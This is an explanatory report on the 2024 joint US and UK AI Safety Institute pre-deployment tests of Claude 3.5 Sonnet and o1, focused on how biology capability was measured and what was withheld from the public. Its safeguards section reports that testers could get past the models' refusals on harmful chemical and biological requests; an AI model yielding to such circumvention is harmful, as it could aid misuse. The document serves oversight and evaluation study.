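# The US and UK AI safety institutes' joint pre-deployment test reports as public evidence on biological risk

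## The two institutes and their early access to AI models

In a pre-deployment evaluation, an outside body tests an AI model before its developer releases it to the public. In November and December 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), a government body, and its British counterpart, the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), published joint reports on two of these tests. The November report covers an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the December report covers OpenAI's o1. Both times, the institutes tested how capable the model was in biology, among other subjects. A model that helps scientists work with pathogens could speed up vaccine development, but it could also help someone make a weapon.

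The public learned rather little about the answer. Both reports have a biology chapter, and both chapters contain only American results, on a public set of multiple-choice questions. The British institute kept its own findings back. The official summary of the November report, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, has half a sentence on the matter: UK AISI "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US Commerce Department agency that housed US AISI.)

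Readers therefore know that two governments tested these models for biological risk before release, but very little about what they found. What readers can conclude from that depends partly on what the institutes had promised to disclose and to whom, and on how the companies came to give them access.

### How the institutes began

The British institute grew out of a deal between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They met in Downing Street in May 2023, and each executive agreed to give the British government access to new models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The Frontier AI Taskforce, a new government team with £100 million in funding, took on the testing.

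Sunak publicly described the deal as "early or priority access", but nobody had yet worked out what that meant. The government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would have allowed a deeper examination than chatting with the models does. The companies refused. Officials dropped the request when they realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and they privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. The two sides then addressed a narrower concern, that company staff might watch the tests and adjust their models to pass. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the testing, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information into the models.

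Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, according to his technology secretary's update to a House of Lords committee (Donelan 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The UK government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), made the Taskforce's research team the core of the new body. The institute would not be a regulator, would not declare any system "safe", and would have no responsibility for a company's decision to release. Ministers argued for a state tester because tests that bear on national security need very sensitive knowledge that only governments have, and because outsiders could not verify the tests that companies ran on their own models. Readers of the 2024 reports have much the same difficulty verifying UK AISI's biology results.

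The American institute dates from the same week. In *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the US Department of Commerce announced that it would set up US AISI inside NIST to support an executive order on AI that the president had just signed, and that US AISI would work with its British counterpart. TIME put the British budget at around ten times the American one. Both institutes have since changed their names.

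All this coincided with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a statement on testing, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). The participants agreed that the risks of new models should be assessed both before and after deployment, and that governments had a growing role in making sure outside tests took place. Sunak argued for this on the grounds that only the companies had tested their models so far. "We shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework," he said, according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023), which also described the agreement as non-binding.

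Under the statement, governments would plan to share test results with other countries where a model was to be deployed, wherever they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". The testing is also meant to support public trust, but the statement does not commit governments to publishing the results.

### What the 2024 agreements have to say about publication

Three months later, UK AISI set out a publication policy in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). It would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate a test. It aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national-security information. Results on biology can easily be sensitive or bear on national security, and those from tests of an unreleased commercial model can also be proprietary.

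On 1 April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding. *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the UK government's official summary, states that the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, and share information across all their work "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The word "contracts" suggests that an agreement with a company could limit what one institute told the other, as well as what it told the public, though the summary gives no example.

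US AISI got its own access in August 2024, when it signed separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a framework under which the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, do joint research with the companies, and give them feedback on safety in close collaboration with UK AISI. The announcement does not cover whether results would be made public or who would decide. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding.

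The American side announced no terms for publication, and the British side announced a policy with wide exceptions. *Our First Year*, by UK AISI's director and chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, restated those exceptions in November 2024, the month of the first joint report. It said the institute could not release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. None of these documents makes clear whether a developer could block or edit a publication.

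A developer could exert influence more simply by ceasing to hand over models. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies and could hardly do otherwise in "a purely voluntary regime". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued that the voluntary framework kept UK AISI from effective access to models, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

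In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly launched a model without giving UK AISI early access, the first time it had left the institute out, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that both companies would hold back further models. An institute that can lose access this way has a reason to avoid embarrassing a developer, but it doesn't follow that either institute acted on that reason in 2024.

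### The British test of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released two models under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The joint report covers the one from October 2024. The earlier one came out on 20 June that year, and UK AISI had tested it too, without the US institute.

The evidence for this is a few lines in Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, which describes the June model and its safety tests. Anthropic wrote that UK AISI tested a near-final version before release and shared its results with US AISI under the April memorandum. The addendum includes Anthropic's own conclusion that the model posed no risk of catastrophic harm, but none of UK AISI's results.

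*Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* (Hersey, 2024) reported that UK AISI had told the news service MLex it would publish some of its test results at some point. According to the article, Anthropic's model was understood to be only the second that any developer had submitted, despite the companies' promises. The first was probably Google's Gemini Ultra. TIME later learned from three people with knowledge of the matter that Gemini Ultra had been tested before release. Two of them said the test had found no significant risks that were not already known.

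The promised portion does not seem to have appeared. When the joint report came out in November, MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) called it the first time the two institutes had shared results of parallel pre-deployment testing. An undated Raconteur article, written after the British institute changed its name, counts published performance tests on just two models, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it gets the year of the institute's founding wrong and should not carry much weight. The joint report does include the June model as a reference model, an already released model that the testers run alongside the new one for comparison, but the scores from that comparison are not the June findings.

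In a forum post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Zach Stein-Perlman guessed that UK AISI had only shallow access to the model for its June test. Anthropic had used internal techniques to get answers that the model would normally refuse to give, and he reasoned that the company would have mentioned it if UK AISI had been given anything similar. His inference rests on what a short document leaves out. The depth of access matters because a tester who meets a refusal learns little about what the model knows.

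### A pre-deployment test, step by step

According to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute's staff write up the method, the scoring rules and a draft report, with the kind of headline claims they expect to make, and get approval for all of it before they connect to the model. If they followed this practice in October 2024, a British biology write-up existed at least in draft.

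The developer then opens access for a limited period. For the upgraded Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that staff first ran early versions of their tests on a "development set" of practice tasks and read through the results by hand, looking for problems that might have made the model seem less capable than it was. They adjusted prompts and test environments to fix what they found before running the full set. While reviewing the results, they also found and corrected a few bugs in the test tasks themselves.

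This tuning, called elicitation, aims to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools or repeated attempts. If staff do too little of it, the score understates what a patient user could achieve. If they tune on the same questions that count towards the score, the score comes out too high, so UK AISI keeps practice tasks and test tasks separate.

Biology tests need one more precaution, which is to avoid asking about anything dangerous. Irving told TIME that testers don't need to ask such questions, because a model that can give detailed advice on experiments with a harmless virus can do the same for a harmful one.

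How far a test goes depends on what turns up and on how much time there is. UK AISI described three tiers, which it called a work in progress:

- Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
- If those suggest a relevant jump in capability, staff add manual work and some probing by experts, for another week or two.
- A significant jump or a concerning finding leads to full expert probing and possibly a study with human participants, which can take several weeks.

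The joint report contains no British biology method, so a reader cannot tell which tier the institute reached.

The two institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the model's release. The report does not list these findings by subject, but they presumably included the British biology results. Anthropic released the model to the public on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their report four weeks later, on 19 November. The institutes warned against reading their results as a sign that a system was safe or fit for release. They also warned that users, with more time, would probably find ways to get more out of the model than the testers had.

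### Capability, uplift and safeguards

Statements about biological tests can refer to quite different measurements. One is capability, meaning what an AI model can do on a task. If a model correctly answers 90 out of 100 questions about why sourdough fails to rise, that result measures its capability, whether or not anyone ever bakes with it.

Uplift is how much better people do with a model's help than with other resources alone. For example, suppose 100 people who have never made bread each get a kitchen and the internet, and 50 of them also get the model. If 30 people with the model make a decent loaf and 20 without it do, the model's uplift is 20 percentage points (60% minus 40%).

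Finally, suppose the developer doesn't want anyone to get sourdough advice from the model, and trains it to refuse. The refusals, and any filters added on top of them, are safeguards. Testers check these safeguards by trying to get the advice anyway.

A good score on one of these does not guarantee a good score on the others. A model might answer every question about sourdough correctly and still give no uplift, because the recipes are all online or because the difficult part is manual skill. It might also give a lot of uplift in the test kitchen but none to a customer it refuses to help. UK AISI's early work shows a gap between knowledge and uplift. In a February 2024 paper, the institute reported that language models' scores on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. It also found that, across the misuse risks it had studied, models and web search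 in many instances gave users broadly the same level of information, though a model's coaching might add something in some cases. The biology chapters of the two joint reports cover capability and contain no measurement of uplift.

### Public attestation

Where the results stay private, the public has to go by what people who saw them are willing to say. A public attestation is a statement by someone who has seen evidence that readers cannot see, offered as a reason to believe something about it. Four questions help in judging one:

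1. What exactly does the statement assert?
2. Who asserts it?
3. What evidence did they see?
4. Would they have spoken had the result been different?

Anthropic's statement about the June 2024 test is good evidence that the test took place, but close to no evidence about what it found. Anthropic said that UK AISI had tested a near-final model and shared the results with US AISI, but not what the results were. Anthropic was selling the model, and although it certainly knew that it had given access, the statement doesn't show how much of UK AISI's findings it had seen. It could have published the same words after a worrying result, as long as it still chose to release the model.

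The lack of an endorsement from UK AISI is not evidence against the June model because, as Ilott and Leung wrote, the institute never endorses the safety of any model.

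## The November 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a much fuller public write-up than the June model. US AISI and UK AISI published a technical report of more than 40 pages covering biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. Six of those pages are about biology, and they cover only the American tests.

All six pages concern one benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing AI models with each other and with people. US AISI used it to measure how well the model could help with practical laboratory research, and took the result as a clue to how someone might misuse the model. A reader therefore has to judge both how well the model did and how relevant the questions are to biological weapons.

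### The LAB-Bench questions

The benchmark is LAB-Bench, the Language Agent Biology Benchmark, which the research organisation FutureHouse released in 2024. Many older science benchmarks resemble textbook exams, and AI models were already scoring at or near expert level on them. US AISI reasoned that a slightly higher score on one of those would provide little evidence about risk. LAB-Bench tests tasks closer to biologists' daily work, such as finding the mistake in an experiment.

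The version that US AISI used has 1,967 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. The main test drew on five of the sets, with 1,166 questions between them:

- SeqQA has 600 questions on reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences.
- CloningScenarios has 33 questions on molecular cloning, a multi-step procedure for joining pieces of DNA and copying the result.
- ProtocolQA has 108 questions on understanding and fixing laboratory protocols, the written instructions for an experiment.
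- FigQA has 181 questions on figures from biology papers.
- TableQA has 244 questions on tables from biology papers.

US AISI thought SeqQA, CloningScenarios and ProtocolQA might be particularly relevant to biological risk because they test core skills for laboratory work with biological agents. But 600 of the 741 questions in those three sets are from SeqQA, and CloningScenarios has so few that any score on it is imprecise.

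The other three sets cover searching the scientific literature, looking things up in biological databases, and reading papers' supplementary files. The report gives no reason for leaving them out of the main test. A likely reason is that the models had no search tools and could not see the material that many of the supplementary-file questions depend on.

Each ProtocolQA question in LAB-Bench presents a public protocol with a mistake deliberately added. A sourdough version might tell the baker to let the dough rise at 60°C, describe the flat loaf that resulted, and offer four possible corrections. The model has to pick the correction that would have made the bread rise properly.

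It isn't obvious what this measures. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, pointed out that someone trying to make a weapon could look up the original protocol, which doesn't contain the mistake. They also noted that LAB-Bench wasn't designed to measure dangerous skills. In their view, a low score on such a benchmark is good evidence that a model adds little biological risk, but a high score is very hard to interpret.

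LAB-Bench also makes the work easier than it would be in practice. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), who include several of its original makers, list the simplifications in *LABBench2*. LAB-Bench used multiple-choice questions because they are easy to grade. It included DNA sequences in the questions, so a model never had to open a file or search a database, and it showed each figure without the surrounding paper. LABBench2 drops most of these simplifications, and the models tested scored 26 to 46 points lower on it than on the matching parts of the original. Some of that drop comes from harder questions, but it still suggests that LAB-Bench scores overstate how useful a model is for real research.

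### Tools, guesses and the human score

LAB-Bench includes a human baseline, the scores of PhD-level experts on the same questions. The experts could use software on some questions and could skip any question, and US AISI had to account for both advantages before comparing their scores with a model's.

US AISI let the models write and run Python code on SeqQA and CloningScenarios, with ready-made packages for handling sequences, simulating cloning and designing primers (short pieces of DNA that mark where copying should start). The models worked without these tools on the other three sets because US AISI did not expect them to help.

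The experts could skip a question by answering "Insufficient Information". In its main test, US AISI removed that option for the models and made them choose an answer every time. Random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, so a straight comparison would have been unfair to experts who had skipped questions. For each skipped question, US AISI therefore credited the experts with the chance of getting it right at random.

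Suppose the experts face 100 questions with four options each. They get 60 right and 20 wrong, and skip 20. Random guessing would get a quarter of the skipped questions right, so their adjusted score is:

60 + 20/4 = 65 out of 100, or 65%

Suppose a model can work out 50 of the answers and guesses the other 50. On average it scores 50 + 50/4 = 62.5%. The model would seem to have beaten the experts if compared with their raw score of 60%, but it falls slightly short of their adjusted score of 65%.

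The adjustment probably still underestimates the experts' scores slightly. People who skip a question can often rule out an option or two, so they would do better than chance if they had to answer. If the experts in the example could narrow every skipped question to two options, they would score 60 + 20/2 = 70%. The real gap between the experts and a model that trails them may therefore be somewhat wider than US AISI measured.

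US AISI also put the questions to the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, reasoning that a new model's effect on the world depends partly on what people can already get elsewhere. US AISI and UK AISI warned against treating the comparison as a ranking. They had tuned their prompts and tools mainly for the two Claude models, so a lead over an OpenAI model might partly reflect that tuning. This bias is cautious for a safety test because it makes the testers more likely to overstate the new model's lead than to miss it.

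### Results by question set

The upgraded Sonnet trailed the human experts on most of the questions, and passed them on one set once it had tools.

| Question set | Without Python tools | With Python tools |
|---|---|---|
| SeqQA | Significantly below experts | Slightly above experts |
| CloningScenarios | Significantly below experts | Significantly below experts |
| ProtocolQA | Significantly below experts | Not tested |
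| FigQA | Significantly below experts | Not tested |
| TableQA | Similar to experts | Not tested |

The model scored higher than the experts on one of the three sets that US AISI considered most relevant to risk, and much lower on the other two. On SeqQA with tools, it also scored higher than all three reference models.

The tools significantly raised the scores of both the upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview on SeqQA, but had no clear effect on CloningScenarios. If US AISI had tested Sonnet without tools, it would have reported that the model was worse than experts at handling DNA sequences, which anyone could have disproved by giving it access to Python. US AISI concluded that where tools help, the score with tools is the better guide to both benefits and risks, because real users often have similar software.

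The same reasoning applies to tools that US AISI did not provide, such as web search, access to the literature and more specialised software, which it expected would probably have raised the scores further. The institutes also spent far less on their tests than it would have cost to pay people to do the same tasks, and they acknowledged that a user willing to spend more might get better results. If low scores are the reassuring kind, as Ho and Berg argue, how much they reassure depends on how hard the testers tried to raise them.

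In a side experiment, US AISI ran all eight sets without tools and let the models skip questions, as the original LAB-Bench paper had done. This makes it possible to measure separately how many questions are attempted and what share of those attempts are right. The imaginary experts above attempted 80 of every 100 questions and got 60 right, or 75% of their attempts. US AISI found that the models generally attempted fewer questions than the experts and also got a smaller share of their attempts right, so skipping more questions doesn't fully explain why they scored below the experts.

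The biology chapter reports these results only in bar charts, on a scale from 0 to 1, and in sentences such as those the table above is based on. It prints no scores, so readers have to estimate from the bars how far below the experts "significantly weaker" is.

The hacking chapter gives much more detail. UK AISI reported that the upgraded Sonnet solved 90% of 29 tasks at the easiest level, against 82% for the best reference model, and 36% of 14 tasks at the next level, against 29%. It counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. US AISI reported a success rate of 32.5% on a public set of 40 challenges, against 35% for the best reference model, and included a table with the success rate on every challenge.

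The lack of exact biology scores was probably a choice about presentation, not an attempt at secrecy. LAB-Bench is public, so anyone could put the same questions to the released model, and the bars in the report already show the approximate scores. The omission still makes the results harder to use, because nobody can quote an exact score from the report or check a later test against one.

### The web summary

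Most readers probably saw the shorter version on the web, which NIST published on the same day and UK AISI cross-posted. It boils the biology chapter down to two findings:

- On a set of multiple-choice research questions, the upgraded Sonnet performed comparably to the reference models and significantly below human experts "in most instances".
- With access to bioinformatics tools, it did better than without them, "at times exceeding measured human expert baselines".

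Both statements are accurate but vaguer than the technical report. "At times" refers to one of the two sets on which US AISI tried the tools. The summary does not name LAB-Bench or the five question sets, so a reader cannot tell that the model beat the experts at handling DNA and protein sequences, a skill that US AISI singled out as relevant to risk. It also omits that the upgraded Sonnet beat the reference models on those questions. Someone who read only the summary would think the new model was about as good at biology as its rivals.

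Here too the other subjects got numbers. The summary prints percentages for hacking and for software development, and none for biology.

The summary warns that the findings are preliminary and that the institutes had limited time and resources. But it omits the technical report's two most important cautions, one about whether the model is safe to release and the other about biological weapons.

### The disclaimer and the missing weapons questions

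US AISI and UK AISI stated on the first page of the technical report that the results do not show whether a system is "safe or appropriate for release." They explained that they had measured capabilities and safeguards in a narrow set of subjects, at one point in time, with methods that were still changing. Estimating how likely and how severe the risks are would require information they had not covered.

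Disclaimers like this are common in government reports, but this one means that nobody can cite the report as a government finding that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was either safe or dangerous. The institutes tested a pre-deployment version and also noted that an updated one might give different results, so even the scores strictly apply only to a version that the public may never have used.

In the last paragraph of the biology chapter's page on future work, US AISI cautioned that its tests had focused exclusively on practical research tasks and had not covered the model's knowledge of "unequivocally risky activities", such as biological weapons. It added that more tests could support stronger conclusions.

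This is a large gap in a chapter meant to examine how someone could misuse the model. The published American tests show how well the model handled ordinary molecular biology, but not whether it could answer questions about how to obtain, produce or spread a dangerous pathogen. There may be good reasons to keep such tests out of a public report, or to leave them to another body, but the report does not give any. If anyone asked the model about weapons, the results are not in the report, although a newspaper reader who learned that two governments had tested it for biological risk would reasonably assume that somebody had asked.

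On the page about future work, US AISI also wrote that multiple-choice tests are most useful when they show that a model knows far less than trained experts. Once a model matches or beats the experts, testers need other methods to find out what the score means in a real laboratory. US AISI suggested open-ended questions, which a model cannot answer by eliminating the wrong options, and uplift studies with practical laboratory tasks.

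By that standard, the CloningScenarios and ProtocolQA results were mildly reassuring, but the SeqQA result warranted a follow-up. The report includes no follow-up for biology. The institutes said they planned more extensive tests of released models but did not say which subjects these would cover.

### The safeguards finding

A model that could help with a weapon is less worrying if it reliably refuses to do so. Both institutes found that users could get around the safeguards they tested. The test requests included some on chemical and biological topics.

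The institutes described this finding as consistent with earlier research on other public AI systems, so it is not specific to Anthropic's model. In its chat tests, UK AISI scored whether the model complied with a harmful request, not whether the information was accurate, so an answer the model gave may still have been wrong. Still, the finding means that readers should not count on refusals to make up for whatever the biology chapter leaves untested.

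### What Anthropic published about the model

Anthropic's launch post for the model, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), mentions the government tests in a single sentence that names the two institutes and describes the testing as joint. In the next sentence, Anthropic reports that it evaluated the model for catastrophic risks and found that "the ASL-2 Standard" remained appropriate.

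ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a scale in Anthropic's own policy on dangerous capabilities. Higher levels require stronger safeguards and tighter security. The important threshold for biology is ASL-3, which a model reaches if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a biological weapon and use it. The same rule covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. By keeping the upgraded Sonnet at ASL-2, Anthropic was stating that the model could not help to this degree.

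Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* gives very little evidence for that statement. Anthropic ran automated tests of the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, had people probe it by hand, and assessed whether it helped non-experts do better on related tasks. The model showed "improved performance" on tests of knowledge and skills. Anthropic judged that it did not require ASL-3 safeguards "at this time".

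The addendum doesn't give scores from these tests, the number of questions or participants, or any indication of how close the model came to the ASL-3 line. Anthropic was more precise elsewhere in the document, reporting that the model completed 14.9% of a set of everyday computer tasks, with a margin of error, compared with 72.36% for humans. For the June model, Anthropic said it had set numerical thresholds in advance, and that exceeding them would have led to a meeting of company staff and outside experts. The October addendum doesn't mention any such rule.

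The addendum twice repeats, almost word for word, the launch post's sentence about the government tests. Anthropic had seen the institutes' initial findings by then, so it could have said more. It did not say whether either institute agreed with its conclusion about biological risk. Like Anthropic's statement about the June test, the sentence is good evidence only that the tests took place.

Anthropic released its next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. In the system card, a developer's own report on a model's tests and safety measures, Anthropic compared the new model with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on several biological tests. The comparison includes a good deal of information about the older model that nobody had published when that model was released.

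Some of it concerns the subject that US AISI had not tested. Outside experts graded answers to 33 questions about biological weapons, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave better answers than specialists with PhDs on 17 of them, well short of the 27 that Anthropic had set as its threshold for concern. Anthropic described the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance as similar and cautioned that hand grading made the results somewhat variable. On a separate multiple-choice test about virology, both models had exceeded the human baseline.

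Anthropic also ran an uplift trial. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its safeguards removed. Among participants from an outside company, the average score was 24% without the model and 50% with it. Among Anthropic staff, it was 27% and 57%. Anthropic considered this uplift acceptable. Every plan still contained mistakes that would have made it fail. According to Anthropic, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed comparably.

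These figures describe the older model only indirectly, since "similar" and "comparably" can cover quite a wide range. They still suggest that the November 2024 picture was incomplete. In the joint report, the model scored below human experts on most of the biology questions, but according to its developer's later account, it outperformed specialists on roughly half of a set of questions about weapons.

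The system card also casts some doubt on the LAB-Bench results. Anthropic ran four of the same question sets, leaving out TableQA, and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only slightly higher than the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on each. Yet it declared the benchmark "saturated" for its purposes and stopped treating it as a valid way to rule out ASL-3 capabilities. Its threshold was human-level performance on all four sets. If the new model had reached or nearly reached that level, the old one can hardly have been far below the experts, but US AISI had found it far below them on three of the four sets.

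Differences in method could account for this. Anthropic sampled several answers to each question and picked the best, and it may have compared its models with the experts' raw scores, without the credit for skipped questions that US AISI added. Neither organisation printed enough figures in its text to confirm this. But the difference in elicitation is a plausible part of the explanation, and if so, US AISI's test understated the model's ability on the questions it was asked.

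## The December 2024 report on OpenAI's o1

On 5 December 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Thirteen days later, the two institutes published their second technical report, along with a short web version titled *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

The biology chapter follows the November one closely. US AISI used the same five LAB-Bench question sets and the same basic scoring, and UK AISI again withheld its findings, using the same wording. But US AISI also tried two new ways of running the questions. One raised o1 to expert level on molecular cloning, and the other mostly lowered its scores.

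### The version that the institutes tested

The institutes received an early version of o1 that had trouble using tools and formatting its output. A model that can't call a Python tool properly will fail a question about DNA for reasons unrelated to biology. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. Some problems remained after the full set of tests, so staff made more fixes on practice tasks and reran all the tests. They warned that a version better at using tools might score higher on many of the tests, and they made no claims about other versions of o1.

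METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had a similar experience with an earlier version of o1. According to OpenAI's (2024) system card for o1, METR estimated that around 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. The model did significantly better once METR had tailored its set-up. METR's tasks were not about biology, but its experience suggests that early versions of o1 could easily look weaker than they were, which makes any low score from the institutes' tests less reassuring.

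The December report has no chapter on safeguards. The version the institutes tested lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public release, so testing its safeguards would have shown little about the product people used. That is probably why the institutes dropped the subject, though they gave no reason. The report therefore contains no government evidence on whether o1 would refuse a dangerous biology request or how easily a user could get around a refusal.

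US AISI had more help this time. The November summary named no outside agencies, but according to the December web summary, experts from the National Institutes of Health (the US government's medical research agency) and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. The technical report doesn't mention either agency, so readers can't tell what the experts did.

In the hacking chapter, US AISI and UK AISI are clearer about the experts' role. They explain that experts from two security agencies read transcripts of the model's attempts and gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the tasks were. The biologists may have done the same for LAB-Bench, or they may have helped with unpublished tests. Their involvement is decent evidence that US AISI could draw on relevant expertise, but it is no evidence that either agency endorsed the results.

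### Twenty attempts at each cloning question

In the main test, which counted one answer per attempt, o1 appeared weaker than the human experts on four of the five question sets and similar to them on the fifth, TableQA. On SeqQA, which covers DNA and protein sequences, o1 scored close to the experts when it had tools. The upgraded Sonnet had scored slightly higher than the experts there in November.

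US AISI then had o1, with tools, answer each of the 33 CloningScenarios questions 20 times, and scored only its most frequent answer to each. By this measure, o1 matched the experts.

Suppose a model answers a four-option question 20 times, picking the right option 9 times and the wrong ones 4, 4 and 3 times. Any single attempt has a 45% chance of being right, but the vote gets the question right. If one of the wrong options had come up 9 times instead, the vote would have got the question wrong, and the model would have received no credit for the times it was right. Voting therefore helps a model that leans towards the right answer but often slips, but not one that keeps making the same mistake. The improvement in o1's score suggests that many of its errors on single attempts were slips.

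This measure is realistic because a user can ask a question 20 times and take the most common answer without knowing which answer is right. The hacking chapters' rule of one success in ten attempts makes sense because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, but someone choosing between four cloning plans can't tell that they chose a wrong one until the experiment fails.

The expert-level result is still rough. Each of the 33 questions is worth about 3 percentage points, and a score near 50% would have a standard error (which the institutes used for their error bars) of roughly 9 points. The comparison is also between 20 attempts by the model and the experts' ordinary scores, and the report does not describe any pooling of the experts' answers.

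US AISI did not try the vote on SeqQA because it would have required too many answers. The cloning questions needed 660 from each model, and SeqQA's 600 questions would have needed 12,000. The omission matters because SeqQA is by far the largest of the sets that US AISI considered relevant to risk. o1 was already close to the experts on it, and a vote might well have raised its score above theirs.

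The November report did not use majority voting, so its finding that the upgraded Sonnet was well below experts at cloning applies only to single attempts. US AISI applied majority voting to its reference models in December, but showed their results only as bars in a chart.

### Sequence questions without answer options

Multiple-choice questions can overstate a model's ability, which is why US AISI had suggested open-ended ones in November. In December it removed the answer options from five groups of 40 SeqQA questions each, a third of the set, so that the model had to produce the answers itself, a format called free response.

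The questions include, for example, how long a copied stretch of DNA will be and how many pieces an enzyme will cut a strand into. US AISI chose these groups because each question has a single unambiguous answer that a computer can mark. Staff also read transcripts to check that the conversion had worked.

Scores generally fell for both o1 and the reference models when the answer options were removed. The exception was the group of questions about counting pieces, where o1 and several other models did about as well without options. US AISI thought this might be because a list of possible totals does little to help a model find where the enzyme cuts.

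Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one. It gave the length of a copied stretch as 380, while the answer key had 379. Asked for the lengths of the pieces after a strand was cut, it answered 50, 876 and 74, while the key had 49, 876 and 75. Both sets add up to 1,000, so if the pieces are listed in order along the strand, o1 found both cuts but placed each one letter too far along.

The original multiple-choice format would probably have hidden these errors. If the options for the first question had been 150, 379, 640 and 900, a model that calculated 380 would have picked 379 and received full credit, whereas the new format gives none for a near miss. Which format is fairer depends on the job, because an error of one letter in the length of a fragment often makes no practical difference, but one missing letter inside a gene can ruin it.

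So the lower scores show that o1's multiple-choice scores overstated how precisely it could do the calculations, not that it had been guessing. US AISI didn't report how many of the wrong answers were near misses, so readers can't tell from the text how much of the drop near misses explain.

### What US AISI did not know

The biology chapter ends with a section on future work, in which US AISI wrote that it remained "uncertain as to how the biological capabilities of o1 may translate" into real-world risks. It named two kinds of missing evidence: more and better sets of test questions, and evidence of uplift, meaning data from laboratory studies showing that a model helps people carry out relevant tasks.

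The November report had no such statement, but it did warn that the tests had not covered the model's knowledge of biological weapons. The December report omits this warning, although its published tests had the same gap. The December chapter gives no evidence that US AISI had since filled the gap, though a reader who compared the two reports might conclude that it had.

By naming the missing evidence, US AISI also set a test for later research.

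### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Some of that evidence arrived fourteen months later, when Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The paper reports a randomised trial that they describe as the largest and longest of its kind. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

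An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. These included o3, a successor to o1. The researchers picked the models partly for their scores on ProtocolQA and cloning questions, so the trial is direct evidence about what such scores mean for a beginner.

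Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work or told them which materials to use. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

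| Outcome | Internet and AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

The differences in the first two rows could fairly easily be due to chance. The third is statistically significant, but it excludes people who dropped out, and the researchers did not correct for making several comparisons.

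There were other signs that the models helped a little. People with AI finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner on average. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate and final steps, and more people with AI than without it reached each step except the last one of the DNA task, for which the models often gave participants the wrong sequences and materials. That step covers much the same subject as the cloning questions on which o1 had matched the experts, which suggests that a high score on those questions is a poor guide to what a beginner can get done. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

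The main result is weak evidence that AI had no effect, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

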